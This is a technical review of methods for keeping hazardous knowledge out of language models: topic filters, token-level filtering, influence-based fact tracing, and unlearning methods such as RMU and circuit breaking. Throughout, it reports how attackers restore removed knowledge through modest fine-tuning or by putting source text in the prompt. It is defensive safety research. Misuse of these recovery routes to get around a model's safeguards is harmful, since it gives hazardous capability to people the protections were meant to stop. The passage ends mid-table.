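# Removing hazardous knowledge from training data: tracing specific facts compared with filtering whole topics

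## The two methods and how they are judged

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. The training corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, a few of which include information that could help someone do serious harm. A developer who doesn't want the model to learn this information can remove text from the corpus before training starts.

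There are two broad ways to decide which text to remove from training data. A topic filter removes text because of its subject, such as everything that looks like advanced virology. Fact tracing starts from one statement that the model should not be able to make, estimates which documents would lead the model to make it, and removes only those. Much of virology is harmless and some of it saves lives, so a method that spares most of the subject is attractive. Whether fact tracing works depends on how reliably it finds the right documents and how many there are.

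### Why remove text before training

Developers more often train a model on everything and suppress the dangerous knowledge afterwards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, or they apply "unlearning", a further round of training meant to erase particular knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that adversaries can easily get around such measures because the knowledge is still in the underlying model.

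There is fairly strong evidence that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the model and only makes it harder to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for erasure. If a model has really unlearned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) should carry no trace of whether 1948 or 1949 is right. To look for traces, they unlearned sets of facts chosen so that knowing some would not help in guessing the others. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 that they had held back. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, as long as the method had left the rest of the model in working order.

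Newer tests give similar results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) evaluates a standard method called RMU, which disturbs a model's internal activity on hazardous text, and a variant of it. After modest retraining, the treated models regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Some other treated models regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. Unlearning may still improve. A technique in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduces how much knowledge retraining recovers, even when the models being compared had forgotten equally well beforehand.

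Even when hazardous knowledge is removed before training, users can put it back by training the model further on hazardous text (fine-tuning), as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. They at least have to find and supply the hazardous text, whereas in Deeb and Roger's experiments, training on a few hundred other facts was enough to restore the removed knowledge.

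### Target, signal and unit

"Topic filtering or fact tracing" sounds like one choice. It is really three, and a developer can make each of them separately.

The target is the knowledge that should be absent. It can be a whole subject or a single fact, such as the year the WHO was founded. Researchers call it the forget domain, and they call the knowledge they want to keep the retain domain. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology.

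The signal is the evidence used to flag a piece of text. It can be what the text says, including its vocabulary, its subject and whether it states the fact, or the text's effect on a model, which training-data attribution estimates. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls this estimation contributive attribution and distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support a statement. An entailing document states or directly implies the fact. An influential document is one that an attribution method estimates to have changed the model's probability of stating the fact, and it may never mention the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) retrieved some influential documents that only reinforced the model's expectations about common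 names or types of relation.

The unit of removal is the piece of text a developer cuts when something is flagged. Most filters discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford also tried cutting single tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeping the rest of the document. They did this partly because of attribution research by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), who found in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that a training text's influence can be concentrated in a single phrase or sentence.

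These choices can be combined freely. Rathi and Radford's token filter targets a topic and uses a classifier's judgement as its signal. In *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) also target a topic and remove tokens, but they choose the tokens by estimated influence. An ordinary text search for "World Health Organization" near "1948" targets a single fact without using attribution. So when tracing outperforms a filter in an experiment, the reason may be the narrower target or the smaller unit, and a simple text search might have done as well.

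### How a topic filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a topic filter in unusual detail. The filter targets biology that could be relevant to weapons.

The topic filter starts with a word list. To build it, a language model extracted scientific terms that seldom occur in general text from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subject. After a second check and the removal of terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, 6,178 terms remained. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. Looking up words takes very little compute, and this step leaves only about 8% of the documents for the more compute-intensive filtering.

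The remaining documents can then go to a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It scores each chunk of a document from 0 to 1 for how likely the chunk is to belong to the unwanted subject. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the whole document is removed. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so a document could be removed because of a single chunk that the classifier rated about 99% likely to be harmless. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had caught.

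The choice of threshold depends on the developer's priorities. In experiments at Anthropic, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document with a classifier and varied the threshold to get different balances of safety and usefulness. They also named influence functions as a signal that future work might use instead of a classifier.

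### How attribution works

Influence functions are the best-known form of training-data attribution. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into modern machine learning. Applied to one fact, the procedure goes like this:

1. Write the fact as a query, consisting of a prompt and the completion that the model should not give. For the WHO example the prompt might be "The World Health Organization dates from the year" and the completion "1948".
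2. Take a trained model and compute its loss on the completion. The loss is a number that is high when the model finds the completion improbable.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss. This is a list with one entry for each of the model's parameters, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little.
4. Compute the same kind of list for every training example, and compare it with the query's list. If the two point the same way, a training step on the example also makes the completion more probable.
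5. Rank the examples by the result, cut those at the top, and train a new model on what remains.

Step 2 needs a trained model, so a developer who has not yet trained one must use an earlier or smaller model as a substitute.

The comparison in step 4 uses this formula, whose result is the influence score:

influence(example, query) = −∇L(query) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(example)

L is the loss and ∇L its gradient. The formula comes from asking what would happen if one training example got slightly more weight than the others. Training would end at slightly different parameters, shifted by −H⁻¹ · ∇L(example) per unit of extra weight. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(query) gives the change in the loss on the query. Removing an example from a corpus of n changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is the score multiplied by −1/n.

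H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measure how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If moving the parameters in some direction would make the model's predictions much worse on many other examples, one example cannot move them far in that direction.

If a model has a single parameter, and the query's gradient is 2, the example's gradient is 3 and the curvature is 6, the score is −2 × 3 ÷ 6 = −1. The negative score means that giving this example more weight lowers the loss on the query, so the example helps the model state the fact. Removing it from a corpus of one million examples would raise that loss by about 0.000001. If the curvature were 60, the score would be only −0.1. Some implementations, including Chang and colleagues' TrackStar, leave out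 the minus sign in the formula so that the most helpful examples have the highest scores.

The derivation of these influence scores assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Koh and Liang tested the scores on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing examples one at a time and retraining, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the real ones. Neither assumption holds for language models, because their loss has no single lowest point and developers normally stop training before it settles. Grosse and colleagues, who computed influence for models of up to 52 billion parameters, warn that in neural networks the scores are a poor match for the effect of actual retraining. The scores instead approximate how the model would change if it had to stay close to its present parameters and predictions.

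Quirke and colleagues tested how well attribution methods predict the results of retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and compared the results with each method's predictions. Perfect prediction would give a rank correlation of 1. Two methods based on influence functions reached 0.26 (EK-FAC, the one Grosse and colleagues used) and 0.18 (TrackStar). MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run instead of relying on the finished model, reached 0.98. Quirke and colleagues suggest methods like MAGIC for filtering biosecurity knowledge, where accuracy is crucial, but these methods need the intermediate states of the training run. The test also used a small model and a short fine-tuning run, which is very different from pretraining.

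Even an accurate score measures something slightly different from what the developer wants to know. Matlin and colleagues stress that slightly changing an example's weight and removing the example are separate interventions, and that an estimate for one does not carry over to the other. Scores for single documents also need not add up to the effect of removing them as a group. If a hundred documents state the same fact, removing any one may change almost nothing, even though removing them all could change a great deal.

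### Recall, precision and collateral loss

The methods can be compared on three measures. The first is recall, the share of the text that should be removed that the filter catches. The second is precision, the share of the removed text that should have been removed. Lowering a filter's threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues' word list, used alone, had a recall of 98% on their test documents. Its precision was 58% on labelled research texts and 44% when the test also included ordinary web documents, meaning that more than half of what it flagged in the second case was harmless.

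Collateral loss is the harmless knowledge or ability that the model loses because of the removal. It cannot be inferred from precision alone, because removing a harmless document may do no damage if many others contain the same information, and a hazardous document may also have taught the model something useful. To measure collateral loss, developers have to train a model on the reduced corpus and test it on the retain domain.

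The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the measures can diverge. A developer has a corpus of one million documents and wants to train a model that doesn't know when the WHO began. Two hundred of the documents state or directly imply the year. A broad filter removes every document that appears to concern the WHO or international health policy. Tracing instead removes the 150 documents that most strongly influence the model's answer when it is asked for the year. A model trained on the full corpus answers 80% of a set of public-health questions correctly.

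| | Broad filter | Short traced list |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 12,000 | 150 |
| Removed documents that give the year | 192 | 90 |
| Recall | 96% | 45% |
| Precision | 1.6% | 60% |
| Documents giving the year that remain | 8 | 110 |
| Score on public-health questions | 62% | 79% |
| Collateral loss | 18 points | 1 point |

The traced list is far more precise and does almost no damage, but it leaves 110 documents that give the year, and the model may well learn it from them. If the developer removed the top 3,000 documents instead, and these included 174 of the 200 that give the year, recall would rise to 87%, but precision would fall to 5.8% and the traced list would begin to resemble the broad filter.

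All of these figures depend on the target. Suppose the developer had instead wanted the model to know nothing about the WHO or international health policy. If 10,000 documents in the corpus actually cover that subject and the broad filter catches 9,600 of them, its recall is still 96%, but its precision is now 80%. The traced list holds only 150 documents, so its recall cannot exceed 1.5%.

### WMDP-Bio, the usual test

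Researchers also need a way to check whether the trained model lacks the knowledge, preferably without publishing dangerous questions. Most of the work on hazardous biology uses WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues. It has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote them about knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge, leads up to it or is a component of it, and removed sensitive material before publication. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together.

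A filtered model could score well above chance on this multiple-choice test without having learned any of the biology. Random guessing yields 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer yields 46%. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the test.

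O'Brien and colleagues made two revised versions of the test. The "robust" subset contains the 868 questions left after they dropped those 405. The "cloze" version has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. Their own unfiltered model scored 53% on the full test, 43% on the robust subset and 36% on the cloze version, so results from the full test and from the subsets are not comparable.

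Strong models also score so high on the benchmark that it leaves little room to tell them apart. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, four open-weight models scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP-Bio.

Fact tracing is also harder because a researcher cannot simply treat each WMDP question as one fact to trace. Deeb and Roger found that some questions in the wider WMDP benchmark draw on the same piece of information and that others test a skill, so they had to build a reduced version for their experiments. For the same reason, a WMDP score is not a count of the separate facts a model knows.

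## Pretraining experiments that remove a whole topic

An attribution-based filter is worth building only if it works better than a topic filter, so it matters how well topic filters work. The most detailed evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained a set of models from scratch and released them. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Anthropic but published less about it. In both experiments, the filtered models knew clearly less about the unwanted subject than unfiltered models did and performed about the same on most other tests.

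### Deep Ignorance: the models and their scores

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from an English web corpus of about 410 million documents. The last 50 billion, a stage often called annealing, had a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions and answers. They added the science so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology to differ detectably from the filtered ones.

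All the models had the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens. To replace the text that was removed, the filtered models were trained twice on a little of the remaining text. Any large gap in scores should therefore come from the filter. Small gaps could be chance, since each version seems to have been trained only once.

The word list came from a collection of 24,453 biology papers that accompanies WMDP-Bio. (The 15,231 papers mentioned earlier are the part used to extract terms; other papers served for tuning and testing.) The two main versions of the filter used the list differently:

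- The strong filter removed every document that the word list caught, in both stages of training. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of those in the final stage.
- The weak filter did the same in the main stage. In the final stage it passed the documents that the list caught to the classifier, and removed only those that the classifier also flagged, which came to 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues replaced them with other documents that the list had caught and the classifier had cleared, most of which were presumably harmless biology.

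They also trained two models with the classifier switched on in the main stage. All scores in the table are percentages. The WMDP-Bio columns show results on the "robust" multiple-choice subset and the cloze version, and guessing yields 25% on both. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 school and university subjects. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and in the last two tests a model completes a passage.

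| Main stage | Final stage | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Word list | Word list (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Word list | List and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
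| List and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

With each of the four filters, the model scored roughly at chance on the cloze version. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models still scored 34% to 37%, so filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Some of the remaining multiple-choice score may come from guessing tricks, which work less well on the cloze version. The cloze version is also harder. Even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on it, so a score of 25% doesn't prove that the filtered model knows nothing.

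The filter may also have lowered scores by removing exam-style text, leaving the models worse at taking tests. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that they had screened with the word list. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them remained.

In the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the WMDP biology papers so that the advanced biology in them was wrong, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. They expected this to lower scores further, but on most of their tests it was more likely to raise them. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. If so, a document can raise a model's WMDP-Bio score without teaching it any true facts. An attribution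 method that used WMDP-Bio questions as its queries could then flag such documents as hazardous because they influenced the answers, even though they taught the model nothing hazardous.

### What the filter removed by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues give precision and recall for the word list, but not for the classifier. They didn't measure precision or recall for either filter on the real training corpora because labelling enough documents would have been too much work, so they looked at random samples of the removed text instead.

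Most of what the filters removed from the final stage came from a collection of scientific papers, and the removed papers were often about medicine, public health or virology. One reviewed whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease, and another compared blood cells from hepatitis B patients with those of healthy donors. The weak filter removed both, so the word list and the classifier had each flagged them.

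Many of the filters' obvious mistakes involved COVID-19. The filters removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of the pandemic. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless too. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

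This over-removal had little effect on the general tests. With the strong filter, the average of the four general scores fell by half a point and MMLU fell by 1.7 points. With the weak filter, MMLU did not change and the average rose by almost two points. That rise came almost entirely from LAMBADA and is probably not a real benefit of filtering. The paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47% in this comparison but 52% elsewhere, so the score seems to vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the data.

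The strong and weak filters differ only in the final stage, so comparing them gives some idea of what the replacement biology did. The weakly filtered model scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU and 2.3 points higher on the cloze questions, but 1.4 points lower on the robust subset. Putting harmless biology back therefore seems to have improved general knowledge a little without clearly restoring hazardous knowledge. But the weak filter also removed fewer documents, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

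In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that the results moved them towards thinking that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. This weakens the case for fact tracing, whose main appeal is its promised precision. If a developer can discard 35 million documents, many of them harmless, and barely see a difference, greater precision could improve results on these tests only slightly.

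However, the tests don't separately measure harmless knowledge within the unwanted subject, which is what a precise method might save. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology knowledge with high-school and college questions, but left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. Vaccine researchers would want a model that knows virology. WMDP-Bio itself asks which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which is useful knowledge for gene therapy, yet losing it counts as a success in this experiment.

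O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a more selective version of the filter, which could have helped to answer this. They set the classifier's threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.0105, and the filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage. They released the model but left it out of their table of results. Its scores would show how much of the effect remains when a filter removes about a ninth as much text.

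### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues chose a broader target: information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They tried six ways of scoring how harmful a document is:

1. A small language model, fine-tuned on examples labelled harmful or harmless.
2. A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a prompt that described what counts as harmful.
3. A comparison between an ordinary model and a copy with extra training on harmful documents. If the copy found a document much easier to predict, the document counted as harmful.
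4. The same kind of comparison, but with harmful documents in the second model's prompt instead of extra training.
5. FastText, a simple and very cheap classifier that works from short word sequences.
6. A search for names on a list of sensitive terms, scored by how densely they occur in the document.

They had no labelled documents to test the methods on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The large prompted model scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

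Using the large model on the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so Chen and colleagues scanned everything with the small one and tested whether adding a second method improved the result. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Adding the large model as a second step made the filter worse, and the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

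The classifier with the best test score made a poor filter. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because real training documents look different from the ones Claude wrote for the test. Another, simpler reason may be that the second step could only clear documents the first had flagged. The combined filter would then have removed less text than the first step alone and missed more of what it was meant to catch. Chen and colleagues did not try the large model as a filter on its own.

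Chen and colleagues' best method for finding documents labelled as relevant failed once they trained a model on the filtered data. A fair comparison between topic filtering and fact tracing therefore requires training models on the data each method leaves behind and testing what those models know.

The result is also a reason to try attribution, which is at least meant to estimate how a document affects a model. But the common attribution methods did poorly in Quirke and colleagues' retraining test, so they could fail in the same way Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

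Chen and colleagues kept the small fine-tuned classifier as their filter. To test it they trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one with the filter and one without. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction, and the calculation works like this:

- The unfiltered model was 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing.
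- The filtered model was 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing.
- The difference is 2.9 points, which is a third of 8.7.

Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as a quarter or as large as two-fifths. Chen and colleagues also compared several thresholds before choosing this one, so the true reduction may be slightly smaller than the reported one.

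O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered accuracy on the full WMDP-Bio test from 52.8% to 39.9%, a 46% reduction by the same calculation. The two reductions don't show which filter is better, because Chen and colleagues' questions covered more than biology and their unfiltered model had much less hazardous knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues give the model's size only as "medium" and don't state how much text they removed.

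Filtering at the chosen threshold caused no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose, though results for mathematics were noisy. Filtering too aggressively mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target. If fact tracing can reduce collateral loss, the improvement should appear in these two subjects.

### How well filtering survives retraining

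O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard it is to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning their models on the WMDP biology papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens, or two passes through the collection). This is a demanding test because the WMDP-Bio questions were written from papers in that collection.

All the models improved, but the filtered ones remained noticeably below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, but a small amount of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, though it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

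Running 10,000 steps takes an attacker little compute. The whole run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs), or 34 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. In the blog post, they claim only that filtering is resistant to retraining, and they don't expect it to withstand unlimited amounts of good data.

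The hope is that good data will be hard for an attacker to get. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that a suitable training set might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. This is a rough guess. Li and colleagues' figure includes writing the test questions, which an attacker could skip, but truly hazardous material may be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers in WMDP.

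In the version published at ICLR 2026, O'Brien and colleagues added a test that bears on whether classifier scores are a good way to choose documents. They fine-tuned models on the 80,000 documents from the final stage that their classifier had scored highest, instead of on the WMDP papers. With the same budget of 150 million tokens, the WMDP papers raised scores more, especially on the cloze questions. However, the comparison favors the WMDP papers because the test questions came from them.

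Filtering may also be less durable in more capable models. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model that was trained with most Rust code filtered out, then switched to unfiltered data. By the time it had closed between half and nine-tenths of the accuracy gap, it had read only 13% to 28% as much Rust as a comparison model had at the same accuracy. Rust has a lot in common with other programming languages, so facts about particular viruses may take longer to relearn. Still, if better models need fewer examples to learn a missing subject, the protection that O'Brien and colleagues measured could shrink over time. Researchers are starting to study similar questions in models trained on protein sequences, as in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

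### Why another experiment found much faster recovery

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report figures in *DETER* that seem to contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous topics, they removed documents from a corpus of educational web pages, starting with the most medical, until a fifth of the tokens were gone. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers from the PubMed archive. At about one billion parameters, the filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues' models had withstood 305 million, roughly 3,000 times as many.

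The two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when its loss on unseen PubMed papers was as low as the unfiltered model's. A model can lower that loss quickly just by learning how medical papers are usually written. The other experiment used WMDP-Bio, where a model generally has to learn particular facts or get better at guessing to improve its score.

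Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models also had to match a weaker unfiltered model, which had about a billion parameters and was trained on some 20 billion tokens of web pages. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was nearly seven times as large and was trained on far more text, including billions of tokens of scientific papers in its final stage. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the fine-tuning settings that restored the knowledge fastest, as a real attacker would. The token counts are therefore useful for comparing methods within each paper but not across the two papers.

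Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to know whether a developer can do more than remove documents. In their method, which they call suppression, the model trains normally on the filtered corpus, but after every 50 steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. They also tested filtering followed by RMU, the unlearning method described earlier. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size.

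| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovery took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone. Removing single medical tokens instead of whole documents only about doubled the number. General ability fell only slightly, though biology, the closest subject meant to be kept, suffered somewhat more. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens needed for recovery were only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, and every model tested eventually recovered. Each model was trained only once, and none was anywhere near the size of a current commercial model.

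Glarou and Jaggi also mention measuring each document's influence as a possible improvement on ordinary filters. But they argue that any such method, including fact tracing, only estimates which documents teach the subject, so a model may still learn about it from what remains. Suppression acts on the model itself, so it can partly make up for documents that the filter missed. It can also be combined with attribution, since a developer could use either a classifier or influence scores to choose the documents to suppress.

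Filtering may work this well only when the target is factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also examined a smaller model that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples of compliance in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a tendency like toxicity doesn't depend on precise information, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents. Fact tracing relies on a stronger form of this assumption, that the documents teaching a particular fact are few enough to find and remove.

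### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone gives it the text. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP biology papers. They meant each question to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for one who had it.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were in the prompt. An AI agent that searches the web and finds the right page is in roughly the same situation. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but fine-tuning removed this protection. None of the defences worked against an attacker who combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

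O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right page may not need the model, so the extra danger could be limited. The weakness can also be useful to a developer that keeps its model's weights private. The developer could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive research. Rathi and Radford suggest another option for these users, training the removed material back into a separate version of the model.

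Fact tracing would have the same weakness, because a model that was never trained on a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt.

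## Experiments with narrower topics and smaller units of removal

O'Brien and colleagues discarded whole documents because of their subject, and many of those documents were harmless. Fact tracing is one way to be more precise, but a developer can also use simpler methods, such as cutting only the words on the unwanted subject or filtering out whole documents on a narrower subject. Neither of these needs attribution, so their precision is a useful baseline for judging what attribution could add.

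### How to label single tokens

In the main experiment on cutting words, Rathi and Radford tried to keep medicine out of their models while preserving biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They based their definition of medicine on what medical exams cover, so it included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not public health, psychology or non-medical genetics.

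To cut single tokens, Rathi and Radford needed a classifier that could judge each token in its context. "Virus", for example, may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Training such a classifier takes examples with a label on every token, which are hard to find. They made their own labeled examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many of these features match something a person can describe, such as "references to health and medical information".

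They labelled the tokens in four steps:

1. They took a ready-made sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google.
2. They had one language model describe each feature and another pick out the medical ones. After they dropped the features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
3. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above average).
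4. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, a step known as distillation. The classifier combines two small language models, one that processes text from left to right and one from right to left. On web pages not used in its training, it reached an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on a standard general-purpose model.

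The experiments used the classifier's labels in two ways. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't use them as context either. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about a medical word from seeing it in context.

### Tokens compared with documents

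Rathi and Radford first compared the token filter with a document filter in models of 521 million parameters. They varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then measured each model's loss on medical and biological papers. Across this range, the token filter gave the better trade-off, raising biology loss less for the same rise in medical loss.

How medical words are spread across the corpus helps to explain this. The token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, but often only a few. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore removes roughly one harmless token for every medical one, and still leaves medical tokens in at least 59% of all documents. Some of these remaining tokens are probably labelling mistakes, but a model can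 learn from small scraps of text. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short French passages in English documents.

For their larger models, they express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more compute a filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. They estimate this from a curve of the unfiltered models' medical loss against training compute. If a filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute only matches an unfiltered one trained with 10, the slowdown is 100-fold. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both kinds of filter had a larger effect in larger models.

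The 7,000-fold figure is uncertain because Rathi and Radford seem to have extended the curve well below their smallest unfiltered model. That model has about a thirtieth as many parameters as the largest and, because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, took about a 900th of the compute. Rathi and Radford also set each classifier at the threshold with the best F1, so the two slowdowns come from filters that do unequal damage to biology.

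Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss may also overstate the effect of masking, because masking directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words. They therefore also tested their largest models on questions. With either filter, the models scored close to chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered models did somewhat worse than the document-filtered one on one of these exams and on the medical part of MMLU. Their scores also dropped slightly in biology, but not in other subjects. Since a score can't fall much below chance, these exams could not have shown a gap as wide as 7,000 to 30.

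Written answers showed a clearer difference between the filters. Rathi and Radford asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Token filtering cut correctness by a factor of 10 to 20 (the paper gives both figures), and document filtering did less damage. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all the filtered models started talking about temperatures in degrees, apparently taking "cold" to refer to the weather.

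A developer may also want the filtered model to refuse questions on the removed subject. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But small token-filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so it may be hard to train different responses to two removed subjects.

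### A second comparison of the two filters

Glarou and Jaggi included both kinds of filter as baselines in their study of suppression, again with medicine as the target and biology as its neighbour. The table gives the rise in loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. A larger rise means the model assigns less probability to the correct answers. The last column gives the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo token removal, as a multiple of the amount needed to undo document filtering.

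| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token removal | Biology, document filter | Biology, token removal | Fine-tuning to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.3× |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.5× |
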